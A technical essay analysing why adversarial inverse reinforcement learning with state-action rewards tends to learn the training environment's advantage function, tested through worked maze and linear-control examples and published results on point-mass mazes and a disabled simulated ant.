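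The method of Zhan and colleagues left the same ambiguity, because g can absorb any share c of V* while h holds the rest. The training objective has the same value for every c, so the share AIRL returns presumably depends on the initial values of g and h and on how fast each learns.

econirl's *Identification Boundary*, a documentation page for a software package that estimates rewards in economics, gives the same warning with weaker evidence. It states that AIRL's guarantee no longer holds when g depends on the action, and reports a diagnostic with action-dependent rewards in which all eight numerical checks failed and the learned policy was at a total variation distance of 0.40 from the target. This looks like a different failure, because a reward that has absorbed a potential still reproduces the expert's policy perfectly in the training environment. A large mismatch there points to poor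 training or to a reward function that can't represent the behaviour. The page also attributes the problem to potentials that depend on the action, whereas the algebra above needs only a potential on states.

### Random transitions settle the ambiguity the wrong way

When an action can lead to several next states, the replacement no longer cancels. Adding γE_T[Φ(s′)|s,a] − Φ(s) to g and subtracting Φ from h changes f by

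γ(E_T[Φ(s′)|s,a] − Φ(s′)).

This averages to zero but is generally nonzero for a particular s′. The discriminator receives particular next states, so its training objective can now distinguish between the splits, but it does not favour the true reward.

To see why, consider what the next state reveals about who acted. The expert and the policy face the same environment, so after the same action in the same state they have the same chance of ending up in each s′. The next state is no help in telling them apart, and the best discriminator ignores it. At the optimum D is 1/2 for every possible s′, which requires

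g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s) = log π_E(a|s)

for all of them. The right-hand side doesn't depend on s′, so h must take the same value at every state that a given action can lead to. If every action can reach every state, h is constant, and g is log π_E plus a constant. Absorption is then complete. Fu and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their own condition that D is 1/2 at the optimum.

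Suppose, as in the first example of an absorbed term, that an attempt to move succeeds 80% of the time. Success leads to a state with value 10, and failure leaves the agent in a state with value 4. If g were the true reward and h were V*, the average of f over these outcomes would equal the advantage, but f would be 1.08 higher than the advantage after a success and 4.32 lower after a failure. Even if the policy already matched the expert, the discriminator would assign the expert a probability of 0.75 after a success and 0.01 after a failure, as if the policy failed more often than the expert. Its average logistic loss would be 1.10, compared with 0.69 if it always output 1/2. Further training therefore pushes h towards a constant and moves the difference in value into g.

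Fu and colleagues describe f in random environments as a "single-sample estimate" of the advantage. This is correct for the sum r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s), but the discriminator doesn't learn that sum if g can depend on the action. Every c is equally good for AIRL when transitions are deterministic, but only c = 1 is optimal when transitions can lead to any state. Environments in between leave some freedom, because h must be equal only among states that are linked as possible outcomes of the same action.

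### The 16-state experiment

Fu and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions. They drew the transition matrices at random, gave a reward of 1 for any action taken in state 0, and started the agent in state 1. They trained the expert policy on this true reward, which they hid from AIRL. They solved each problem with soft value iteration, which applies the smoothed Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle, so poor optimisation is an unlikely explanation for the results.

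AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when it learned a state-only reward, but it recovered "a shaped advantage function" when it learned a state-action reward. The true reward is nonzero only in state 0, where all four actions earn the same bonus. Because they all earn it, the bonus cancels when the advantage is computed within that state. The remaining differences between actions depend on where they led in the training environment, so the table of advantages doesn't show that state 0 is the goal.

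Fu and colleagues then replaced the transition matrix and optimised a new policy for each learned reward. The state-only reward gave a policy that performed as well as the optimal policy for the true reward. The state-action reward gave a policy only marginally better than choosing actions uniformly at random.

Copying the old policy would explain this result, though this is an inference. If the new matrix is independent of the old one, an action that the expert favoured because it often led to state 0 is now no more likely to lead there than any other. A policy that follows the expert's preferences should therefore reach state 0 about once in 16 steps on average, roughly as often as the uniform policy. The random transitions also support this explanation, because if every action can reach every state, a state-action g is optimal only when it absorbs the transitions completely. Adding h to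 the discriminator does not change that prediction.

The returns alone can't confirm that the learned reward is the advantage, because an absorption of c = 0.75, or some potential unrelated to V*, might do just as badly under a completely new transition matrix. The direct test would compare the transferred policy with the expert's old policy. The two should be identical if absorption is complete, but Fu and colleagues report only the returns. They do write of their experiments as a whole that in several cases the advantage "simply encourages mimicking the expert policy".

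Fu and colleagues' recovery theorem for AIRL assumes deterministic transitions, so it does not cover the state-only reward's success here. However, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such recovery holds with high probability for large random transition matrices.

### Adding the missing information

Turning log π_E back into the true reward requires one more fact for each state. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this into their definition of transfer: they first normalise the reward and only then optimise it under the new transitions. The normalisation fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy μ. Call this average m(s). By the theorem of Cao and colleagues, every candidate reward has the form

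log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γE_T[v(s′)|s,a].

Averaging over the actions of μ and setting the result equal to m(s) gives one linear equation per state for the unknown values v(s). These are the Bellman equations for following μ, and they have exactly one solution because γ is below 1.

If m is correct, this recovers the true reward and the agent adapts properly to T′, but if m is only a convention, the old transitions can stay in the reward. One standard convention that van der Laan and colleagues list makes the rewards of all actions in a state sum to zero. In the three-state problem, this gives a reward of 4.5 for a1, −4.5 for a2 and 0 for every action in G and B. The true reward for being in G is lost, and after the swap the agent still prefers a1 by 9. The convention is wrong for the kind of problem Fu and colleagues tested, where the reward depends only on the state.

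Hao and colleagues write that their target stage "does not imitate the source policy", which is true if the normalisation describes the real task. Their main contribution is a way to estimate the source and target problems jointly, which reduces the effect of errors from the source data. Better estimation doesn't help with a wrong m, because both estimators they compare estimate the same normalised reward.

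### Preferences can teach the same function

An algorithm can also learn the advantage without demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of short trajectory segments, and an algorithm fits a function that scores each step, so that the segment with the higher total score is more likely to be the preferred one. Researchers usually interpret this function as the reward. Knox and colleagues consider what happens if people instead judge segments by regret, which is how far each decision falls short of the best one available. A step's regret is the negative of its advantage, so the same algorithm would then learn the advantage function A*.

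The two interpretations can disagree. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A segment that takes two steps towards the goal and one that takes two steps away both have a total reward of −2. Their regrets are 0 and 4, since the second agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Most people would presumably prefer the first segment, and Knox and colleagues cite their own earlier work as evidence that regret predicts human preferences better than total reward does. The experiments in this paper use synthetic preferences generated from regret, so they show what follows if people judge by regret, but not how often people do.

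Knox and colleagues find that using the advantage function as a reward does surprisingly little harm in the original environment. An exact A* even speeds up learning. A learned approximation is riskier because adding a constant to it changes none of the predicted preferences, so the data don't force its maximum in each state to be 0, as it is for the exact A*. If some loop of states then has a positive total reward, an undiscounted agent can repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode even when it should continue. In 1,080 runs on small gridworlds, using the learned function as a reward performed differently from acting greedily on it in 75 cases, and the bias toward looping or ending the episode predicted which did better in 73 of them.

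Knox and colleagues extend the argument to the fine-tuning of chat models, where an action is a whole response and the transition is the user's next message. Developers commonly optimise each response on its own, for which the advantage is the right thing to maximise. Knox and colleagues mention adaptation to changed dynamics as a reason to want an actual reward function instead. A learned advantage has already averaged over how users used to reply. A clarifying question that scored well because users usually answered it would keep its high score after they stopped answering.

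## A maze whose wall moves

When the learned reward is the advantage function from training, the policy that was optimal in training stays optimal under that reward, however the transitions change. In a maze whose wall has moved, that policy can lead the agent into the wall.

### Eight cells in a ring

Eight cells form a ring, numbered 0 to 7. The agent starts in cell 0 and can step to either neighbouring cell. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal in cell 4, where the episode ends. There is no discounting. During training, a wall closes the passage between cells 5 and 6. If the agent tries to move through a wall, it stays where it is and still receives −1.

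The distances to the goal from cells 0 to 7 are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 6 and 5. Cell 6 is two cells from the goal, but the wall forces the agent to go the long way round. V* is minus the distance d, so the advantage of a step is

A*(s,a) = −1 + V*(s′) − V*(s) = −1 + d(s) − d(s′).

Each step along 0-1-2-3-4 shortens the distance by 1 and has an advantage of 0. A step in the wrong direction lengthens it by 1 and has an advantage of −2. Pushing against the wall from cell 6 leaves the distance unchanged, so its advantage is −1.

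When the wall moves to the passage between cells 2 and 3, the agent should go the other way, 0-7-6-5-4, which takes four steps and has a true return of −4. With the advantage as the reward, these steps earn −2, −2, −1 and 0, a total of −5. The agent can earn more by walking to cell 2 and pushing against the new wall forever. Every step of that plan earns 0, because each action was optimal in the training maze, where moving on from cell 2 led to cell 3. No learned reward is positive, so 0 is the highest possible total, and the agent never reaches the goal.

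The table gives the learned reward at complete absorption and at a general strength c, along with a version that keeps the shaping on (s,a,s′).

| Move after the wall has moved | Result of the same move in training | Advantage (c = 1) | Strength c | Shaping on (s,a,s′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→7 | cell 7 | −2 | −1 − c | −2 |
| 7→6 | cell 6 | −2 | −1 − c | −2 |
| 6→5 | stayed in 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
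| 5→4 | cell 4 | 0 | −1 + c | 0 |
| Open route in total | | −5 | −4 − c | 0 |
| Each push from 2 towards 3 | cell 3 | 0 | −1 + c | −1 |

Across the two plans the agent is choosing between, the residual δ is nonzero for only two moves. Each push in cell 2 gets a bonus of c, which at c = 1 cancels the penalty for taking a step. The correct route goes through the newly opened passage from cell 6 to cell 5, and that step gets a penalty of 5c because in training cell 6 was five steps further from the goal than cell 5.

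If c is below 1, each push has a reward of c − 1. Pushing forever therefore has a return of negative infinity, so the undiscounted agent takes the open route, which has a return of −4 − c. This agent fails only if absorption is complete, whereas any c above 1/2 was enough to cause failure in the three-state swap.

This tolerance depends on the agent having unlimited time. If the episode ends after N steps, the total penalty for pushing is N(1 − c), which is less than the open route's 4 + c whenever N is below (4 + c)/(1 − c). With c = 0.9, the agent pushes against the wall in any episode shorter than 49 steps. Discounting has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9 and the potentials recalculated to match, the total penalty is 10(1 − c) for pushing forever and 3.44 − 0.75c for the open route, so the agent pushes once c exceeds about 0.71. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.95. An agent that discounts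 more heavily needs less absorption to go wrong, because most of the penalty for never arriving lies in the distant future.

### Rewards that survive the move

If the shaping stays a function of (s,a,s′), the reward for a step is −1 + V*(s′) − V*(s), where s′ is the cell the agent actually reaches. A push that leaves the agent in cell 2 now earns −1. The step from cell 6 to cell 5 earns −1 − 1 + 6 = 4, because cell 6 used to be six steps from the goal and cell 5 is one step away. The open route earns 0 in total, which is its true return of −4 plus the 4 that shaping adds to every route from cell 0 to the goal. The agent takes the open route because the penalty for pushing forever is again unlimited.

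The shaped reward in the ring is a counterexample to a theorem by Fu and colleagues as they word it. They state that a reward r(s,a,s′) must be state-only if it gives the right policy under all transitions. The shaped reward depends on s′ and still gives the right policy wherever the walls are. Their proof uses a reward on states and actions, r(s,a), and the claim is correct for such rewards. Suppose every action in a state leads to the same next state. If the true reward is state-only, a soft-optimal agent chooses evenly among its actions, and a learned r(s,a) can reproduce this only if it gives all of them the same reward.

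The true reward in the ring is state-only, −1 in every cell except the goal. A learner restricted to state-only rewards could not have absorbed the distances. The absorbed term depends on the cell alone only if both moves from each cell lead to the same potential. Cell 0 leads to 7 and 1, so those two must have equal potentials, and cell 1 leads to 0 and 2, so those two must as well. Such pairs link even cells to even ones and odd cells to odd ones, which would still allow two different potentials. The wall also links even cells to odd ones, because the agent can reach cell 4 or stay in 5 from cell 5, and can reach cell 7 or stay in 6 from cell 6. The potential must therefore be the same in every cell. To guarantee that a state-only reward transfers, Fu and colleagues require such a chain of links between all states, which they call the decomposability condition.

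### The point-mass maze

Fu and colleagues tested a continuous version of this problem, in which a point mass moves in two dimensions towards a goal in a small maze. In training the mass has to go around a wall on the left, and at test time the wall has moved so that the mass has to go around on the right. They learned a reward from demonstrations in the first maze and optimised a new policy for that reward in the second.

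They did this with both state-only and state-action rewards for AIRL and for GAN-GCL, the earlier adversarial method that compares whole trajectories. As a baseline, they trained a policy with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which imitates the expert without recovering a reward, and used it unchanged in the second maze. They also optimised the true reward directly with TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to see what score was achievable. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

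| Method | Input to the reward | Score after the wall moved |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | true reward | −8.45 |
| AIRL | state | −8.82 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 |
| GAIL | none (old policy reused) | −29.9 |
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 |
| GAN-GCL | state | −41.8 |

Removing the action from AIRL's reward closes 98% of the gap between the state-action version's score of −31.2 and the score for the true reward. The state-action version does about as badly as reusing an old policy, as we would expect if its reward had absorbed the training maze's transitions. Fu and colleagues also report that the state-action rewards encourage the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocks.

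The similarity between −31.2 and −29.9 is weak evidence by itself, since an agent that gets stuck near the wall for some other reason might score about the same. A bad score in this maze can also have causes other than absorption. GAN-GCL fails even with a state-only reward, and according to Fu and colleagues it learns poorly even in the original task.

According to an appendix, AIRL's reward part g is linear in the continuous tasks, while the shaping part h is a small neural network. If the inputs to g are just positions, velocities and forces, g can represent roughly a linear potential and no more. Such a potential gives the same bonus for pushing in a given direction everywhere in the maze. That could be enough to keep an agent heading for the left side, but the direction that the full advantage rewards most changes along the path. The maze would then be a case of partial absorption, which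 is possible with deterministic transitions because AIRL fits the demonstrations equally well at every c.

### Two other ways to fail

Moving the wall changes the transitions and sends the agent into a corridor that the demonstrations never entered. In the ring, a strictly optimal expert visits only cells 0 to 4. The learned rewards in the table above assume that the learner also knows what the expert would do in cells 5, 6 and 7. Without that knowledge, the learner has to extrapolate.

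AIRL probably assigns too low a reward to the unused corridor. Early in training, the policy enters the corridor and the expert does not, so the discriminator learns to attribute anything there to the policy, which lowers the reward. The agent might later avoid the corridor for this reason alone, even if the reward had not absorbed the training maze's transitions.

The second alternative concerns the order in which the discriminator is trained on the policies. Luo and colleagues argue that rewards from adversarial training depend on the policy as well as on the transitions. By the end of training, the current policy is nearly as good as the expert, and the discriminator may have lost the ability to recognise the poor policies from the first rounds. A new policy that starts from random behaviour resembles those early policies, so the final discriminator may give it misleading rewards. Luo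 and colleagues therefore build their reward from an ensemble of discriminators saved during training.

Fu and colleagues knew of this problem. They write that a reward taken from the end of training is difficult to optimise from scratch because it has overfitted to the latest policy. To reduce the effect, they also trained each discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations. This makes forgetting less likely in the maze but doesn't rule it out.

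The three explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Absorbed term | Poor coverage | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy, old maze, usual start | succeeds | succeeds | can fail |
| New policy, old maze, start in the unused corridor | succeeds | can fail | can fail |
| Moved wall, demonstrations from every part of the maze | fails if absorption is strong | succeeds | can fail |
| Moved wall, state-only reward | succeeds | can fail | can fail |

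The first two tests don't change the transitions, so an absorbed potential cancels and does no harm. For example, in the old ring, an agent that starts in cell 7 should return to 0 and go on to the goal. It will if its reward is the advantage, but it may not if its reward was extrapolated from the other side of the ring.

Fu and colleagues ran the last test in the maze, and AIRL succeeded. The state-only and state-action versions learned from the same kind of demonstrations, so the missing visits to the corridor can't be enough to cause the failure. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because a state-action reward also needs values for actions the expert rarely took, such as heading right at the start. Poor coverage could therefore hurt the state-action version more than the state-only one.

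Their 16-state experiment comes closer to the third test. The randomly drawn transitions take the expert all over the state space, so coverage should be good. The learned functions were tables, in which changing one entry doesn't affect the others, so the kind of forgetting seen in neural networks is unlikely. The state-action reward failed there too, so absorption can cause this failure without the other two mechanisms, but this doesn't show how much each contributes in the point-mass maze.

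One could also check the learned reward directly by adding it up around closed loops. Without discounting, the absorbed term sums to zero around any loop in the old maze. In the ring, stepping from 0 to 1 and back earns (−1 + c) + (−1 − c) = −2 for every c, the same as under the true reward. Pushing against the old wall is a one-step loop and earns −1 for every c. A learned reward that gives correct loop totals in the old maze but wrong ones in the new maze has absorbed a potential. Poor coverage or forgetting would generally make totals wrong in the old maze too. This check requires the true reward, which is available in a simulation.

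### Later runs of the maze

Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) run the first of these tests in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They record a score during reward learning, then freeze the reward and train one new policy on it in the same environment, then another in an environment with different transitions. One of the tasks is the point-mass maze with its layout flipped.

Their own method, TRIRL, deals with forgetting through the way it updates the reward. In each round a classifier estimates the logarithm of how much more often the expert visits each state-action pair than the current policy does. The reward then becomes

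(1 − ε) × old reward + ε × β × estimate,

where ε is the step size and β sets the strength of the signal. Each update keeps most of the old reward, so what the classifier learned about early policies fades gradually. The policy changes only a little in each round, which normally means it isn't yet optimal for the new reward. Diwan and colleagues prove that it is optimal for a reward with a smaller step, ε/(1 + η), where η measures how strongly the limit on policy change was binding. They therefore shrink the step to that size after each policy update.

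The normalised scores in the maze are as follows. NEAR is another imitation method that the comparison includes.

| Method | During reward learning | New policy, same maze | New policy, flipped maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIRL | 1.03 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.001 |
| AIRL | 0.45 ± 0.12 | 0.35 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.64 |
| NEAR | 0.28 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.09 | 0.29 ± 0.13 |

AIRL's score drops by 0.10 when a new policy learns from the frozen reward in the same maze, and by a further 0.29 when the maze changes. We can't confidently attribute the first drop to forgetting and the second to absorption, because AIRL was already doing badly before either step, and the spread of 0.64 in the flipped maze is far larger than the drop there. Diwan and colleagues note that only a fraction of the baseline runs converged to any meaningful performance. Their table also has just one column for AIRL, so we can't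 tell from it whether removing the action from the reward would have helped. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect state-only result of 2017, and they provide little evidence about absorption.

The case for forgetting is stronger on another of their tasks, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. AIRL scores 0.68 during reward learning but 0.12 when a new policy learns from the frozen reward. The transitions are the same in both cases, so an absorbed potential can't explain the drop. Ordinary trouble in training the new policy may explain part of it, since TRIRL's score on Hopper also falls, from 0.49 to 0.36.

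TRIRL reached 0.96 in the flipped maze, so a method can evidently do well there without demonstrations that cover the other corridor, unless TRIRL's demonstrations did include it. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that this success doesn't mean TRIRL has resolved the ambiguity in the demonstrations. For the transfer tests, they used a variant whose reward is linear in the output of a feature encoder. This restriction may have kept the transitions out of the reward, much as restricting the reward to states does.

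### The optimiser matters too

Zhang and colleagues found that the reward AIRL learns in the maze depends on which algorithm trains the policy during reward learning. They compared PPO, which learns only from the current policy's recent experience, with SAC (soft actor-critic), which also reuses older experience. They learned rewards in a maze with the opening on the right, then tested them in a maze with the opening on the left and in another called PointMaze-Multi. Rewards learned with PPO transferred well when SAC trained the new policy, but those learned with SAC transferred poorly whether SAC or PPO trained it.

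Because they varied the two stages separately, the poor results with SAC must come largely from the learned reward, not from a failure to optimise it. If both versions gave the reward the same inputs, as one would expect, the inputs alone don't determine how well a reward transfers.

SAC did complete the shifted maze in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020), which combined it with a state-only reward, though results varied widely between runs. Arnob trained the policy on just the state-only part of the reward, leaving out the shaping and entropy terms that AIRL normally includes. In his earlier comparison on an unmodified four-legged robot, this had given much better imitation than AIRL's usual signal, but he used only one random seed.

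Arnob's runs also point to a failure unrelated to the reward. He started from the policy that had already learned the first maze, and he notes that such a policy explores little. In the ring, an agent that starts with its old policy will spend most of its time pushing against the new wall, even if its reward is correct. It has to reach cells 7, 6 and 5 by chance before it can learn that they lead to the goal. Arnob let an expert agent act for 0 to 100 steps before handing over control, so that learning began in varied places. Scores improved and varied less between runs.

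He got a similar contrast by changing which parts of the policy could learn. One version of his policy blends several component policies, with a separate network setting the weights. Retraining only that network failed in the shifted maze, while retraining the components as well let the agent learn the task. A low score after transfer can therefore come from the new policy's training, so before blaming the learned reward, one should check that the same procedure succeeds with the true reward. Fu and colleagues did this with TRPO, so at least the optimiser doesn't explain their state-action result.

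### Demonstrations from more than one maze

Another way to reduce the uncertainty is to let the expert demonstrate in several mazes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to choose them. The experiment uses sets of 100 generated mazes, each with 49 states, four moves and a waiting action. The mazes in a set have the same starting state and the same rewards at three goals, but their walls are placed randomly. Choosing mazes actively takes 20 demonstrations to reach the same performance as cycling through them with 100.

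The selection rule often picks mazes that the expert can't solve. If walls block every goal but leave the rest open, a soft-optimal expert wanders evenly, which shows that the cells it can reach all have the same reward. It also visits corridors that it would ignore if it were heading to a goal.

Demonstrations from a second maze improve coverage and also restrict the potentials that the reward can contain. If adding them fixes a transfer failure, either effect could be responsible. To isolate the effect of coverage, one would have to keep the walls where they were and start the expert in the unused corridor.

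## A controller whose actuators change

In the maze, a reward could fail because the demonstrations never covered the corridor the agent later needed. A linear control problem avoids this difficulty because the best action is proportional to the state, so seeing the expert's action at one nonzero state is enough to determine the expert's whole rule. The problem can also be solved exactly for every actuator, the part that turns a command into movement.

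The state x is one number, such as a cart's distance from its target. The controller chooses a push u, positive or negative, and the cart moves to

x′ = x + bu,

where b is the strength of the actuator. Each step costs x² + u², so it is expensive to be far away and expensive to push hard. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, and the controller minimises the total. In training b = 1, and there is no discounting.

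Suppose the lowest total cost from x has the form V(x) = Px². The Bellman equation is then

Px² = min over u of [x² + u² + P(x + u)²].

Setting the derivative 2u + 2P(x + u) to zero gives u = −Px/(1 + P). Substituting this back gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² = P + 1, whose positive solution is P = 1.618. The expert's rule is therefore u = −0.618x, which shrinks the distance to 38% of its previous value at every step. The total cost from a starting state x₀ is 1.618x₀².

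If absorption is complete, the learned cost of a step is the true cost plus the change in V that the step caused in training:

x² + u² + P(x + u)² − Px² = x² + 2Pxu + (1 + P)u².

Because P² = P + 1, this equals (1 + P)(u + 0.618x)², which measures how far the push is from the one the expert would have chosen. It is zero when u = −0.618x and positive for any other push, so following the old rule gives a total learned cost of zero whatever b is and wherever the cart ends up.

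### Stronger, weaker and reversed actuators

For a general b, the same derivation gives P = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 1/b²). Under the old rule, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.618b and has a true cost of 1.382x². If the factor lies between −1 and 1, these costs add up to 1.382x₀²/(1 − (1 − 0.618b)²). Otherwise the total grows without bound. The table gives the true costs for x₀ = 1.

| b | Factor per step, old rule | Total cost, old rule | Lowest possible cost |
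|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.62 | unlimited | 1.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.64 | 2.56 |
| 1 (training) | 0.38 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 1.46 | 1.21 |
| 3 | −0.85 | 5.11 | 1.10 |
| 3.5 | −1.16 | unlimited | 1.08 |

At b = 3 the old rule overshoots the target and lands almost as far away on the other side. The best rule for that actuator, u = −0.303x, pushes about half as hard. Above b = 3.24 the old rule makes each overshoot larger than the last, and the system is unstable.

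If the actuator's wires are swapped, so that b = −1, each push moves the cart further from the target. Starting from x = 1, the cart reaches x = 123 after ten steps. The next step has a true cost of about 20,900, but the learned cost of that step and all the earlier ones is zero.

A weak actuator does much less harm. The old rule still pushes in the right direction, and its total cost is at most 12% above the minimum, however small b becomes.

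### The product of state and push

To see where the old actuator is stored, keep b as a letter. The absorbed term is

P(x + bu)² − Px² = 2Pbxu + Pb²u².

The true cost contains no product of x and u, so the cross term 2Pbxu comes entirely from the training environment. It lowers the learned cost of a push whose sign is opposite to that of x, which was correct when such a push brought the cart closer. It is also the only term that depends on the actuator's direction, since b² is the same for b = 1 and b = −1. After the reversal, the residual in the learned cost is P(x + u)² − P(x − u)² = 4Pxu, or 6.47xu, which lowers the learned cost of every push that now goes the wrong way.

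Restricting the learned cost to the form αx² + βu² would keep the old b out of it. A quadratic potential px² would add the cross term 2pxu, which this form doesn't allow, so p must be zero and the expert's rule then determines the ratio of α to β. Unlike a state-only cost, the restricted cost still penalizes pushing. But it is correct only if the true cost has no cross term either, which the demonstrations can't confirm.

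With absorption of strength c, the learned cost is x² + u² + c(2Pxu + Pu²). Solving the Bellman equation again with this cost gives a new rule for each b. The true costs of these rules, starting from x₀ = 1, are as follows.

| c | True cost at b = 3 | True cost at b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.72 |
| 0.9 | 1.53 | 1.83 |
| 0.99 | 3.05 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 5.11 | unlimited |

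At b = 3 the damage grows smoothly with c, mostly in the last tenth of c's range. At b = −1 the damage jumps at c = 1. For any c below 1, the learned cost is positive whenever the cart is away from the target, so letting the cart run away forever has an unlimited learned cost and the controller avoids it. As in the maze, the controller must look far enough ahead to avoid this. With c = 0.99, the old rule has a lower learned cost than the stabilising one over any period of up to six steps.

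### Leaving the push out of the cost

A state-only cost αx² has no cross term, so it can't encode the old b. It also doesn't penalize the action u, so the controller jumps to the target in one step with u = −x/b. This has a true cost of (1 + 1/b²)x₀². In training, that is 2x₀², 24% more than the expert's cost, and no choice of α reduces it.

AIRL's separate shaping term can't replace the missing penalty. A quadratic shaping term with coefficient H contributes 2Hxu + Hu². To reproduce the expert's advantage, H would have to equal both 1.618, to match the cross term, and 2.618, to match the u² term.

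When the actuator changes, the state-only rule always pushes in the right direction, but with the wrong amount of effort. Its total cost is 1% above the lowest possible at b = 3 and 24% above it at b = −1. At b = 0.1, its total cost from x₀ = 1 is 101, nearly ten times the lowest possible, because it still applies enough effort to reach the target in one step. The rule from the completely absorbed cost has a total of 11.5 there, so it is far better for a weak actuator.

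The recovery theorem of Fu and colleagues doesn't cover this problem, because the true cost depends on the push.

### The ant with two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues made a similar change to the ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They trained it to run forwards and learned rewards from its demonstrations. They then disabled and shrank its two front legs and trained a new policy for each learned reward. Arnob reports that the gear ratio, which converts a joint's command into torque, is 1 for the disabled joints and 150 for the others. In terms of the linear problem, b fell to 1/150 of its old value in the disabled joints, though the shorter legs also changed the geometry.

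The scores are again means over five runs. The score for AIRL with a state-action reward comes from *Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology (test)*, a page on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results.

| Method | Input to the reward | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL | state | 130.3 |
| AIRL | state and action | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL | state | −43.4 |
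| GAN-GCL | state and action | −44.8 |
| GAIL | none (old policy reused) | −58.8 |

Only the state-only version of AIRL learned to move forwards. The ant had run sideways in training, but with its front legs disabled, it turned to face the direction of travel and then crawled with its two hind legs. It could hardly have learned this gait by copying the expert.

The state-action reward did about as badly as reusing the old policy. As in the maze, this result is consistent with absorption but doesn't establish it. GAN-GCL isn't a very useful comparison because it scored only 460.6 on an unmodified ant, where GAIL scored 1,358.7.

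In the linear problem, the old rule lost no more than 12% when the cart's only actuator was weak, but it can lose more when one of several actuators fails. Suppose the cart has two, with x′ = x + u₁ + u₂ and a cost of x² + u₁² + u₂². The best rule sets each push to −0.366x. If the second actuator stops working, the first should increase its push to −0.618x. Under the completely absorbed cost, the controller keeps both pushes at −0.366x, although the second now takes effort and has no effect, and the total cost is 31% above the lowest possible. An ant has to coordinate several joints in each leg and can get stuck or fall over, so its old gait could plausibly fail altogether.

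### Why the state-only ant falls short

Removing the action from AIRL's reward closed 98% of the gap to the true reward in the maze but only 48% here. An obvious reason may be that a reward without the action can't penalize actions. Fu and colleagues don't give the formula for the ant's true reward. The standard ant and half-cheetah tasks in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated test environments, subtract a penalty proportional to the squared motor commands, and theirs probably do too.

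Their imitation experiments offer indirect evidence. The environment stays the same, so absorption does not affect the scores. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations.

| Task | Expert | AIRL, state and action | AIRL, state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 |
| Ant | 1,537.9 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,811.2 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 |

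On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, removing the action from the learned reward cut the score by about half. A substantial penalty on actions in the robot's true reward would explain this, but the other tasks don't suggest a large effect in general. On the ant the loss was 12%, whereas the state-only reward fell 59% short of the true reward once the legs were disabled. A missing penalty could matter more after the change, as it did for the weak actuator. For example, a state-only reward gives the ant no reason to stop sending commands to legs that no longer respond. How much this lowers the score depends on the size of the penalty.

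Arnob's results make the action penalty a less convincing explanation for Half-Cheetah. He combined a state-only reward with SAC, and on both Half-Cheetah and the ant this imitated about as well as a strong imitation method that doesn't recover a reward. So a state-only reward can be good enough for imitation on Half-Cheetah, and the score of 891.9 may partly reflect how Fu and colleagues trained the policy.

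The choice of optimiser also affects scores on the disabled ant. With the true reward, SAC averaged 1,089 in Arnob's runs, compared with 315.5 for TRPO in Fu and colleagues' runs. If the two simulations score the ant in the same way, 315.5 is far below what the damaged body can do, and better training might raise the state-only score of 130.3 without any change to the reward. The linear form of AIRL's reward in these tasks may also limit the score, since it can favour forward speed but not, for example, a particular range of body heights.

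### A better optimiser with a worse reward

Replacing the optimiser during reward learning had a drawback. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used SAC to train the policy inside AIRL and compared it with PPO. On four simulated robots, including Half-Cheetah, SAC learned faster and came close to the expert's score. They also updated the policy several times after each discriminator update, so the improvement may not be due to SAC alone. The first version of the paper (Zhang and Zhou, 2024) reports the same advantage for SAC on the unmodified ant.

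But the rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, as in the maze. On both the ant with disabled legs and the ant with legs twice as long, learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best, and performed nearly as well as SAC with the true reward. This combination did well with rewards taken from six different points late in training, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky stopping time.

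If the learned reward can bring the disabled ant that close to the true-reward result, a missing action penalty can't be a serious handicap there. The shortfall that Fu and colleagues found would then come mostly from how the reward, the new policy, or both were trained. Arnob's algorithm, which used SAC for both stages, failed to relearn walking on the disabled ant, which fits this pattern, although he also started from the old policy. Arnob himself suspected that the proportions of the ant's body had made the task easier for Fu and colleagues' method.

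Zhang and colleagues explain the poor transfer by the entropy bonus in SAC. Their Theorem 1 states that for a state-only true reward r(s), AIRL with SAC recovers

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) + γαE[log π*(a′|s′)],

where f is some function of the state, α is the weight of the entropy bonus and π* is the expert's policy. The last term depends on how random the expert will be in the next state. Both the next state and the expert's policy depend on the training transitions, so the old environment gets into a reward that takes no action as input.

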